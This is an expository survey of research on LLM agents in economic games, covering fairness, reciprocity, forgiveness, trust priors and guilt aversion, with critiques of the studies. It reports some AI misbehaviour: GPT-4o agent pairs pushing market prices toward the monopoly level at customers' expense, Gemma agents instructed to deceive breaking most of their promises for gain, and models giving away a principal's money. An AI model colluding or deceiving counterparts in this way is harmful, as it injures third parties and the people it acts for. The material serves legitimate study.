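A purchasing agent that splits $100 equally with another company's agent might dislike inequality, care about the other side or simply halve whatever it is asked to divide. These dispositions would lead to different behaviour when the payoffs change, so economists can partly separate them by observing the same player in several games.

### Three motives for sharing

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard formula for inequality aversion in 1999. If player i receives xᵢ and the other player receives xⱼ, then i's utility is

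Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The parameter α measures how much player i dislikes each dollar of being behind, and β measures how much i dislikes each dollar of being ahead. Only one penalty applies at a time, and a player with α = β = 0 is purely selfish.

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers $2 out of $10. A responder who accepts gets $2 but ends up $6 behind, for a utility of 2 − 6α. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and a utility of zero, so the responder rejects if α is above 1/3. If the responder accepts, the proposer's utility is 8 − 6β, compared with 5 from an equal split. A proposer who doesn't fear rejection therefore prefers the equal split only if β is above 1/2. The same threshold applies to dictators, because each dollar they give away costs them $1 and narrows the gap by $2.

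An altruist values the other player's money regardless of who has more. Altruists would accept the $2, since rejecting it hurts both players, and a strong altruist might give away more than half. An inequality-averse player would never give away more than half, because doing so would leave them with less money and put them behind the other player.

A Kantian player asks, "What if everyone did this?" In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) model this concern as a weight κ on the payoff a player would get if the other player followed the same strategy. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between a 50–50 split and an unequal one, such as 60–40, and each player is equally likely to have either role. If everyone proposes 60–40 and accepts it, players average 50 points, the same as if everyone split equally. A Kantian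 player therefore has no objection to the unequal split, but does object to rejecting it, because rejection wastes most of the points.

### GPT-4o and human players

Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play this game as well as a trust game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o played each of the 18 versions 50 times, always in a fresh conversation. It stated what it would do in both roles and what it thought others would do. The comparison group was 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier experiment.

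The table gives the percentage of cases in which each player made the choice. It includes o4-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-4o trained to be selfish | GPT-4o trained to be Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 2 | 100 | 98 |
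| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate with a cooperator | 31 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate with a defector | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust game: send money | 44 | 97 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: return money | 33 | 95 | 0 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 51 | 96 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 49 |

GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people, but its behavior barely changed with the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of people who cooperated when moving first ranged from 18% to 43% depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. GPT-4o also predicted that only 67% of others would reciprocate cooperation, although it did so itself 98% of the time.

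GPT-4o's apparent reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the wording of the instructions. It cooperated with defectors 2% of the time, as shown in the table, when the researchers adapted the instructions for a machine, but 95% of the time when they used the original instructions written for people. Lu and colleagues describe the results as robust to this change. That is fair for most of the choices, but not for this one, because cooperating with nearly all defectors isn't reciprocity.

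The researchers then estimated which values of α, β and κ best fitted the choices. For GPT-4o, β was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, while α was only 0.04, compared with 0.16. The Kantian weight was small for both, at 0.05 and 0.10. In other words, GPT-4o chose as if it greatly disliked being ahead and barely minded being behind. (The researchers call β "guilt", but it isn't guilt in the usual sense.)

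These numbers summarise the model's choices, and Lu and colleagues stress that they don't reveal its internal preferences. They can mislead even for people, because a single value can't represent a mixture of selfish and generous people. A β of 0.24 implies that people in the dictator game keep everything, but on average they give away over a quarter. The estimates for GPT-4o are also unsettled. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later summary of the same project by Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives a β of 0.67, an α of 0.18 and a Kantian weight indistinguishable from zero. Both sets of estimates show a strong dislike of being ahead, but only the earlier set shows indifference to being behind. *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, estimated inequality aversion from other allocation choices and, according to Lu and colleagues, found that models' preferences shifted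 with the framing.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

The researchers trained the selfish and Kantian versions of GPT-4o on 400 prisoner's dilemmas each. Every example included the reasoning and the choice that would maximise that version's utility function. The selfish function counted only the player's own payoff, while the Kantian function gave equal weight to that payoff and to what would happen if both players acted alike.

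The Kantian version seems to have learned more than a habit of cooperating. In five of the six prisoner's dilemmas, it always cooperated with a cooperator, but in the sixth it did so only 32% of the time. That game paid each player 45 points for mutual cooperation. If only the second player defected, it paid 90 to the second player and 10 to the first. Players are equally likely to move first or second, so if every second mover defected on cooperators, players would average 50 points, more than they would get from universal cooperation. A Kantian moving second should therefore defect on a cooperator in this game, and the trained model usually did.

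The training transferred less well to the ultimatum game. Both a selfish player and a Kantian should accept any offer, yet the trained versions rejected about half. The selfish version rejected every 85–15 split, and the Kantian version rejected 98% of them. The selfish version also returned money in over half of the trust games. Training on one game changed behaviour in the others but did not make it consistent with the intended motive.

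Some effects appeared well outside these games. Both versions were asked about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish version agreed to buy it in 20% of cases when the passengers were family, compared with 87.5% when they were co-workers. The Kantian version's rate stayed at around 65% to 67%.

In a simulated market with two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When the instructions emphasised long-term profit, pairs of ordinary GPT-4o agents charged an average of 1.84, selfish pairs 1.73 and Kantian pairs 1.64. GPT-4o's readiness to cooperate benefited its rival at the customers' expense. A disposition that looks prosocial in a two-player game can be harmful when the players' gains come from people outside the game.

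### A mechanism for giving

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of such choices inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, while it played the dictator game. The model gave away 46.4% of the sum under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features, to find the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. Some of these features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while others made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely.

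Next, while the model was answering the generous prompt, they replaced the values of 328 features with those recorded under the selfish prompt, and giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. These features were relatively more active on problems that require several steps of reasoning. Replacing a similar number of features associated with quicker judgements lowered giving by only 1.0 point, and replacing randomly chosen unclassified features lowered it by 0.6.

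In another experiment, the researchers combined the features into a single adjustment to apply under the neutral prompt. The generous adjustment moved the model towards equal splits, and the selfish one moved it towards giving nothing. This also worked in other games. As the sender in a trust game, the model normally passed on 16.4% of its money, but this rose to 43.2% with the generous adjustment and fell to 2.8% with the selfish one. The adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model prefer larger numbers.

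This is good evidence that some of the same internal features affect sharing in several games, at least in one small model. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the researchers found the features by comparing a prompt about a generous character with one about a selfish character. The features may therefore help the model play whichever character the context suggests.

"Altruism" may not be the right name for what they found. In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment raised the offers the model made, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. An altruist should become more willing to accept a low offer. The pattern looks more like a norm of equal division.

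The paper also notes that many of the features relate to negative words, such as "hate" and "sad", and suggests that the model may be avoiding something like guilt. But changing the features linked to sentiment had little effect on giving, which is evidence against that explanation.

### Offers and rejections

Results for models released in 2025 vary too much to support a general claim that agents are generous. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) adapted an experiment on Indian villagers to test ten models with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to offer more than the villagers had.

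People usually offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, than in the dictator game, where they can't. Only five of the ten models did so, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish the two games. A model might also give more because the other player can't refuse, which would be a recognisable kind of fairness, but we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

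In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found an even wider range in the ultimatum game, with average offers from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Offers above half can't come from inequality aversion or from any sensible fear of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig call them altruistic and suspect that training for helpfulness went too far. Some may instead come from misreading the prompt, which told models that they had $10 "to distribute" between two players and then asked them to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute".

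Rejections are better evidence of a concern for fairness than offers, since they cost the responder money. In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o rejected unequal splits about as often as people did (8% against 9%), but its rejections were concentrated in the most extreme case. It rejected 46% of 85–15 splits, compared with 19% for people. A responder who rejected that split lost only 5 points, giving up 15 but still receiving 10. When the split was 80–20 and rejecting it meant losing 10 points, GPT-4o rejected only 4%, compared with 12% for people. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini never rejected a split.

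Agents can be told to care more about their share. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned agents greedy, fair or selfless outlooks, and how easily pairs reached a deal depended on the combination. But the agents had up to five rounds to agree, so an early rejection was a bargaining move that lost them nothing unless the talks eventually failed. These results give little reason to expect that agents without such instructions would refuse unfair terms when they would lose a lot by refusing.

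### Generosity with someone else's money

In most of these games, the money is nominally the model's own, but a deployed agent usually divides money that belongs to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If the formula held, a hospital's purchasing agent with a β of 0.61 would give suppliers half of any gain it could have kept for the hospital.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments on what the public considers appropriate when a model acts on somebody's behalf. The 2,658 participants came from representative samples in Britain and the United States. They rated each possible way of dividing a sum, from giving nothing to giving everything, and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which rewarded them for reporting the shared norm instead of their private opinion.

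In the dictator game, participants rated an equal split of £10 as the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when a model was responsible. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating was 0.21 lower for giving £4 and 0.20 lower for the equal split. Since an equal split is not stingy, part of the effect may be a dislike of delegation itself.

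The ultimatum experiment suggests that a model can also be too generous. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model than when it came from a person, by 0.12 to 0.17 on the same scale. For low offers, they made no clear distinction between the two. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people see excessive generosity as unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. That is plausible, but the differences are small, and the dictator experiment offers little support because participants rated gifts of £8 or more about the same whether a model or a person made them.

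Some models are already less generous with a person's money than with their own. Araujo and Uhlig's estimates imply that, with $10 at stake and a human responder, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 80% when playing for itself but advised a person to offer about 25%. But being less generous doesn't always serve the person being advised. In the same situation, GPT-5 mini advised offering about 3.5% on average. People often reject offers below 20%, so anyone who followed that advice would probably have received nothing.

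An agent that handles other people's money should therefore deal honestly with the other side and refuse to exploit an obvious mistake, but let its principal decide whether to give anything away. Dictator games don't measure this kind of fair dealing, because a dictator can keep everything without deceiving anyone. The public seems comfortable with an agent that defends its principal's interests, at least when it is responding to an offer, since participants judged a model's rejection of a person's offer to be no less appropriate than a human responder's.

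## Trust, reciprocity and forgiveness in repeated games

In most of the games so far, the players met only once. A purchasing agent that orders from the same supplier every week can respond to what the supplier did last week, for instance by paying promptly after a good delivery or disputing the invoice after a bad one. Such a relationship lasts longer if each side rewards good conduct and discourages bad conduct. It also needs some forgiveness, because sooner or later a delivery will be late through nobody's fault.

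### Three answers to a defection

Economists study such relationships by having two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. Generous tit-for-tat is the same as tit-for-tat, except that the player sometimes cooperates when the partner has just defected.

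*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses two probabilities, p and q, to describe strategies that react only to the partner's last move. A player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and with probability q after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q between 0 and 1. The difference p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Grim trigger doesn't fit this scheme because it depends on the whole history.

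The three strategies look identical until somebody defects. Suppose Ann and Ben both use the same strategy, and in round three Ann means to cooperate but presses the wrong button. As in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each cell of the table gives Ann's move and then Ben's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

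| Both players use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD | 21 |
| Grim trigger | CC | CC | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD | 15 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | CC | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC | CC | CC | 23 |

Without the slip, each would have earned 24 points. Under tit-for-tat, Ben punishes Ann in round four, Ann punishes Ben for that in round five, and they keep taking turns until another mistake, which might restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. Under grim trigger, one slip ends cooperation for good. In the generous example, Ben retaliates once and Ann forgives him. If each forgives a defection one time in three, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

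Too much forgiveness can encourage cheating. A partner who deliberately defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 points in the next round if punished. If the other player forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − q). This falls below 2 once q exceeds one third, so occasional cheating then raises the partner's score.

Mistakes don't have to be common to cause trouble. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, cite a 1985 result by Molander that tit-for-tat collapses under arbitrarily small error rates. Their own approach is to have a player estimate whether a defection was intended. If a fraction ε of moves go wrong, and Ben believed with probability b that Ann meant to cooperate, then after seeing her defect he should believe that she slipped with probability

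bε / (bε + (1 − b)(1 − ε)).

When one move in ten goes wrong, Ben still thinks it 68% likely that Ann slipped if he was 95% sure of her beforehand, but only 31% likely if he was 80% sure. How much he should forgive therefore depends on how much he already trusted her.

Even reasoning about intentions doesn't always sustain cooperation. In simulations, Mahadew and Shock paired simple learning programs (not language models) that both reasoned this way. They cooperated well when mistakes were rare, but the cooperation rate fell to 25% as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. Once one program had retaliated on purpose, the other had good evidence of hostile intent.

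### GPT-4's grudges

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes the first well-known test of how language models handle a defection. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every remaining one, much as a player using grim trigger would. Leng and Yuan reported similar behavior in other games, where GPT-4 was less inclined than people to reward cooperation but readily retaliated.

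The unforgiving behavior persisted when the prompts were reworded. In the journal version of the paper, Akata and colleagues (2025) varied the labels, the order of the options, the cover story and the length of the game, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two of the label and payoff variations, both of which used coins.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 was holding a grudge. Its partner was going to cooperate regardless, and defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points a round instead of 8, so GPT-4 scored higher by never forgiving. When the researchers told it exactly what the partner would do, it defected from the start, which looks like exploitation. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three. People also forgive more readily when they know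 that others can make mistakes. GPT-4 seems to have been able to forgive, but it needed the prompt to suggest a reason.

GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If both choose one player's favourite, that player gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often alternate, and the researchers gave GPT-4 a scripted partner that did so. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it scored nothing in half the rounds.

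GPT-4 did recognize the alternating pattern. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was correct from round five, and from round three when it only observed the game. When the researchers had it predict before each choice, it began to alternate too. They then tested both versions with 195 people. In Battle of the Sexes, people who played against the predicting version coordinated more often and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but scores did not. GPT-4 had the social knowledge it needed but didn't use it until prompted. The other tests above also show this gap between knowing a norm and acting on it.

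### Twenty-five models

Affonso provides the broadest comparison, with 25 models from seven developers, 38 games, 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. The models behaved fairly similarly in auctions, coordination games and games that test how many steps ahead a player thinks. They differed greatly in ten cooperation games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

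The table gives cooperation rates in percent for some of the models. The two middle columns correspond to p and q, and the last two cover the end of ten-round games.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
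| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the models clearly reciprocated. A few defected almost regardless of what the partner did, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2% of the time) than after cooperation (14.3%). Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found the same tendency in a much smaller Llama model, whose cooperation rate was 28 percentage points higher after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A partner who noticed this could get more cooperation from such a model by exploiting it.

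Affonso calls these patterns "strategic personalities" and attributes them mainly to how each developer trains its models. The data support the claim that models differ, but several of the more specific conclusions are weaker than they look.

The nine leading models, including both Opus models, faced only scripted partners, with one trial for each combination of game and partner. The 16 cheaper models also played one another, with five trials per combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its partners do, and some models had more cooperative partners than others. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for partners of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, whose own overall cooperation rate was 39.8%.

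After the first round, Opus 4.6 cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 37%. If Opus had kept its own values of p and q but faced partners who cooperated as often as Haiku's did, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time by a rough estimate, reducing the gap from 31 points to 12. This correction may go too far, because a model that cooperates also leads partners who reciprocate to cooperate more. Still, much of what Affonso takes for a difference between Anthropic's larger and smaller models could be a difference in how often their partners cooperated.

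Affonso describes most of the Claude models as "strict reciprocators" with some forgiveness, and the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders". These labels are based on each model's probability of cooperating immediately after its partner defects. But that probability is zero under both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so a low value can't show that a player holds grudges. The two strategies differ in how a player treats a partner who has defected and then gone back to cooperating.

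The labels are also based on few instances of forgiveness. After a partner defected, Opus 4.6 cooperated in about eight of 179 decisions and Gemini 3 Pro in about five of 181. GPT-4.1 forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet the paper classifies it as a strict reciprocator.

In round ten, the last, Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 games (57%). Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in over half of its games in round nine but in none in round ten. People cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that some Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may instead not be inclined to reason backward from the last round.

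An inability to reason backward is a poor explanation for cooperation in the last round, because a player in round ten only has to notice that no round follows, and the prompt gives both the round number and the total. The model may value cooperation, or it may have settled into tit-for-tat and kept copying its partner. In some of their written reasoning, the Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests concern for the partner, though such explanations don't always reflect what caused a choice.

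### Changes between versions

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across a similar series of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the defection rate less than doubled, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure comes from comparing the *cooperation* rates of GPT-4o Mini and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano.

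The larger models don't continue either trend. Among OpenAI's, the rate fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% of rounds and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 35.7%. The low rates for OpenAI's small models may partly depend on the task. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models generate strategies for the repeated game. When the prompt asked for a neutral attitude, strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with one another 88% of the time.

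So the warning about upgrades still holds, but in a weaker form. A new version may well cooperate more or less than the old one, but nobody could have used these trends to predict which. A company that relies on its agent's reciprocity would have to test the agent again after every update.

### Newer evidence on the last round

Developers have since released successors to the leading models in this comparison. A more recent experiment covers some of the same model families and complicates the findings about the last round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The payoffs were those of the game between Ann and Ben, with two points added to each.

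"Generous" partners always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. "Extortionist" partners cooperated just often enough to tempt the model into cooperating while they took more than their share. Before the game, the researchers told the model whether its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, they showed it a picture of the partner's face expressing joy, regret or anger.

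The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (61.9%) than with those who had a bad one (41.5%). Faces had no overall effect on these models, although they had influenced an older group that included GPT-4o.

In the last round against generous partners, Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad one, it cooperated more when the partner's expressions had been friendly. Gemini 3 evidently does not defect at the end in every setting, although Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten. De Melo and colleagues used a longer game, a cover story and information about the partner, and they asked for an explanation of every choice. One of these differences may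 explain the conflicting results.

The researchers also ran a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. They often defected to match an uncooperative partner, so some of their apparent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma may have been confusion about the payoffs. All three newer models cooperated every time. This makes it less likely that Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round because it misread the payoffs, though it doesn't show that the model cared about its partner.

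Models also seem to react to a partner's strategy more uniformly than people do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size of the partner's strategy was 0.18 for people in an earlier version of the experiment, 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Sonnet 4.6. These figures partly reflect how much the players differ from one another. A hundred people will include some who forgive nearly anything and some who cheat whenever they can, whereas a hundred runs of one model are closer to a hundred games with the same person. This matters for institutions that rely on a mixture of dispositions, as Ostrom's commons do.

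### What models expect of others

A player who expects to be cheated has little reason to cooperate first, however willing it is to reciprocate. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried to measure what models expect of a partner they know nothing about. They used the trust game and asked how much of the tripled money a receiver would return to the sender.

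The researchers show a model five past exchanges and ask what fraction of the money the next receiver will return. If it answers 0.4, they simulate five new exchanges in which receivers return about 40%, show those to the model in a fresh prompt, and ask again. Five exchanges are too few to determine the answer, so each estimate shifts towards what the model already expected. After enough repetitions, the starting numbers no longer matter and the answers reflect that prior expectation. The researchers tested 20 models this way, with 270 chains of 30 repetitions each.

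The human benchmark was the return rates in Johnson and Mislin's collection, which average about 37%. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that people would return less than they do. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if they described two kinds of receiver.

Yan and colleagues' prompt asks the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economist and predict what a receiver in a trust game will do. This tests the model's predictions about other people, although the paper sometimes reads as if it had measured how trustworthy the models are. GPT-4.1's predictions may have come close to the human data because its training data included writing about trust games. The human data are also averages of whole experiments, which vary less than individuals do, so a model can match their spread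 without predicting a realistic range of individual behaviour.

The researchers tested whether these expectations were connected to behavior. They had GPT-4.1 play the receiver after seeing one earlier exchange, then compared its returns with predictions based on different starting expectations. The typical error was 0.119 using GPT-4.1's own expectations, 0.127 using the average human expectation, and 0.161 assuming no particular expectation. So there is some connection, but the test barely distinguishes GPT-4.1's expectations from those of people in general.

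Expectation and conduct can also come apart, as they did for GPT-4o in Lu and colleagues' games.

GPT-4.1 gave more weight to a sender's warmth than to their competence when predicting how much receivers would return. It expected them to return 18% to a sender described as neither warm nor competent, about 20% if the sender was only competent, 35% if only warm and 45% if both. People also tend to weigh warmth more heavily than competence when they judge others. This similarity is only partly useful to an institution, because a sender can easily be described as warm regardless of what they have done.

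### Forgiving real mistakes

None of these experiments put a language model in Ann and Ben's position, where moves go wrong by accident and both players bear the consequences. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) did so with Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model. Two agents played 30 rounds without knowing how long the game would last, and a program reversed one move in ten at random.

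Agents that couldn't talk to each other were bad at returning to cooperation after both had defected. An agent told only to maximise its own payoff tried to cooperate again after such a round only 9% of the time. In one game, an agent defected on purpose in round six to see how its partner would respond. One agent then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had concluded that the other wouldn't change, and they defected until the end.

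When the researchers let the agents exchange messages, the chance of returning to cooperation rose from 9% to 22%. In one of these games, after both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Agents without instructions to deceive broke their promises to cooperate about 1% of the time.

Agents that the researchers told to deceive broke 84% of their promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can respond by refusing to cooperate, but in a four-player game with a shared resource, the other players couldn't cut the deceiver off without harming one another. Allowing messages in that game raised the earnings of a single deceiver among three benevolent agents from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered each of the others' from 2.14 to 1.38.

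### The human features that appear

Conditional cooperation is the human disposition with the best support in language models. Most of the leading models in these experiments cooperated with partners who cooperated and stopped when their partners stopped, without being told to reciprocate. Their choices also depended on a partner's reputation. A few models' explanations mentioned tit-for-tat, so the models may have been partly reproducing the well-known theory of these games.

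Unprompted forgiveness is much rarer. GPT-4 forgave only when told that partners make mistakes, Gemma forgave only with messages, and most of the leading models Affonso tested cooperated less than 5% of the time after a defection. Generous tit-for-tat would forgive up to a third of defections at the payoffs used. Affonso's paper gives no human rates for the same games, so these figures can't establish that models forgive less than people, but they suggest that the models would often do badly where accidental defections are common.

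The models' behaviour at the end of a game doesn't look especially human either. In groups of people, most defect in the last round, but some keep cooperating. Under fixed conditions, a given model tended to make the same choice every time, and that choice depended on the model and, for Gemini 3, on the setting. A counterpart that knew which model it was dealing with could exploit this predictability, for example by delivering the final order late to an agent that always cooperates to the end.

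The graduated sanctions Ostrom described depend on both sides being willing to move past a first offence. Agents that reciprocate strictly would punish the offence, but a designer would have to add a way for them to return to cooperation, perhaps by telling them how often mistakes occur or by letting them explain themselves. Their explanations would need to be checked, since deceptive Gemma agents gained most when they could talk.

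## Guilt and shame

People who explain a missed delivery often tell the truth, partly because they would feel guilty about lying. Whether agents have anything that has the same effect depends on what "guilt" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

Suppose a purchasing agent promises a small supplier an order by Friday. The supplier turns down other work, and the agent then buys from someone else. "Guilt" in the formula for inequality aversion is only a dislike of being ahead, the trait for which GPT-4o had a high estimate. An agent with this dislike would mind only if it ended up better off than the supplier, whether or not it had made a promise. An agent with guilt aversion would mind because the supplier was counting on the order. An agent with guilt in the ordinary sense would feel bad afterwards and perhaps offer compensation. Some researchers also use the word for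 anything that works like making amends, whether or not the agent feels anything.

Shame needs an audience and, unlike guilt, concerns the person more than the act. In an example from *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), people feel guilt for having told a lie and shame for being liars.

### Letting people down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Guilt in Games* (2007) gives guilt aversion a formula. If player i's choice affects one other player, j, then i's utility is

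uᵢ = mᵢ − θ × Gᵢⱼ,

where mᵢ is i's money, θ is i's sensitivity to guilt, and Gᵢⱼ is the part of j's disappointment that i could have avoided. Disappointment is the amount by which j's payoff falls short of what j expected at the start. Player i can't see what j expected, so i has to act on a guess.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested a simpler version with a trust game that resembles hiring a contractor. If the client doesn't hire, both get $5. If the client hires and the contractor slacks, the contractor gets $14 and the client gets nothing. If the contractor works, the contractor gets $10 and the client has a five-in-six chance of $12, which is worth $10 on average. A client who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the contractor slacked or was unlucky.

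Let τ be the contractor's guess about how likely the client thinks it is that the contractor will work. The client then expects 10τ dollars, and a contractor who slacks takes all of that away. The contractor works if

14 − 10θτ < 10.

With θ = 0.5, a contractor who thinks the client is 90% confident values slacking at $9.50 and works. If the client seems only 50% confident, slacking is worth $11.50 and the contractor slacks. A promise can change this calculation by raising the client's confidence.

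Without messages, 44% of contractors worked. When contractors could first write to the client, 67% worked, and the share of pairs in which the client hired and the contractor worked rose from 20% to 50%. Messages from clients had no such effect. Across this version and one with a better outside option, 79% of contractors who promised to work did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Contractors who worked also thought clients expected more of them.

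Guilt aversion probably isn't the whole explanation. Contractors who promised estimated clients' confidence at 63% on average, while the others estimated it at 55%. That difference seems too small to explain such a large gap in behaviour. Some of the gap may exist because people who already meant to work were more likely to promise. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate the explanations and concluded that people also value keeping promises for its own sake. But a bare promise isn't enough either, since participants in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) who could send only a ready-made promise behaved much like those who could send no messages.

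### Wrongs that nobody can trace

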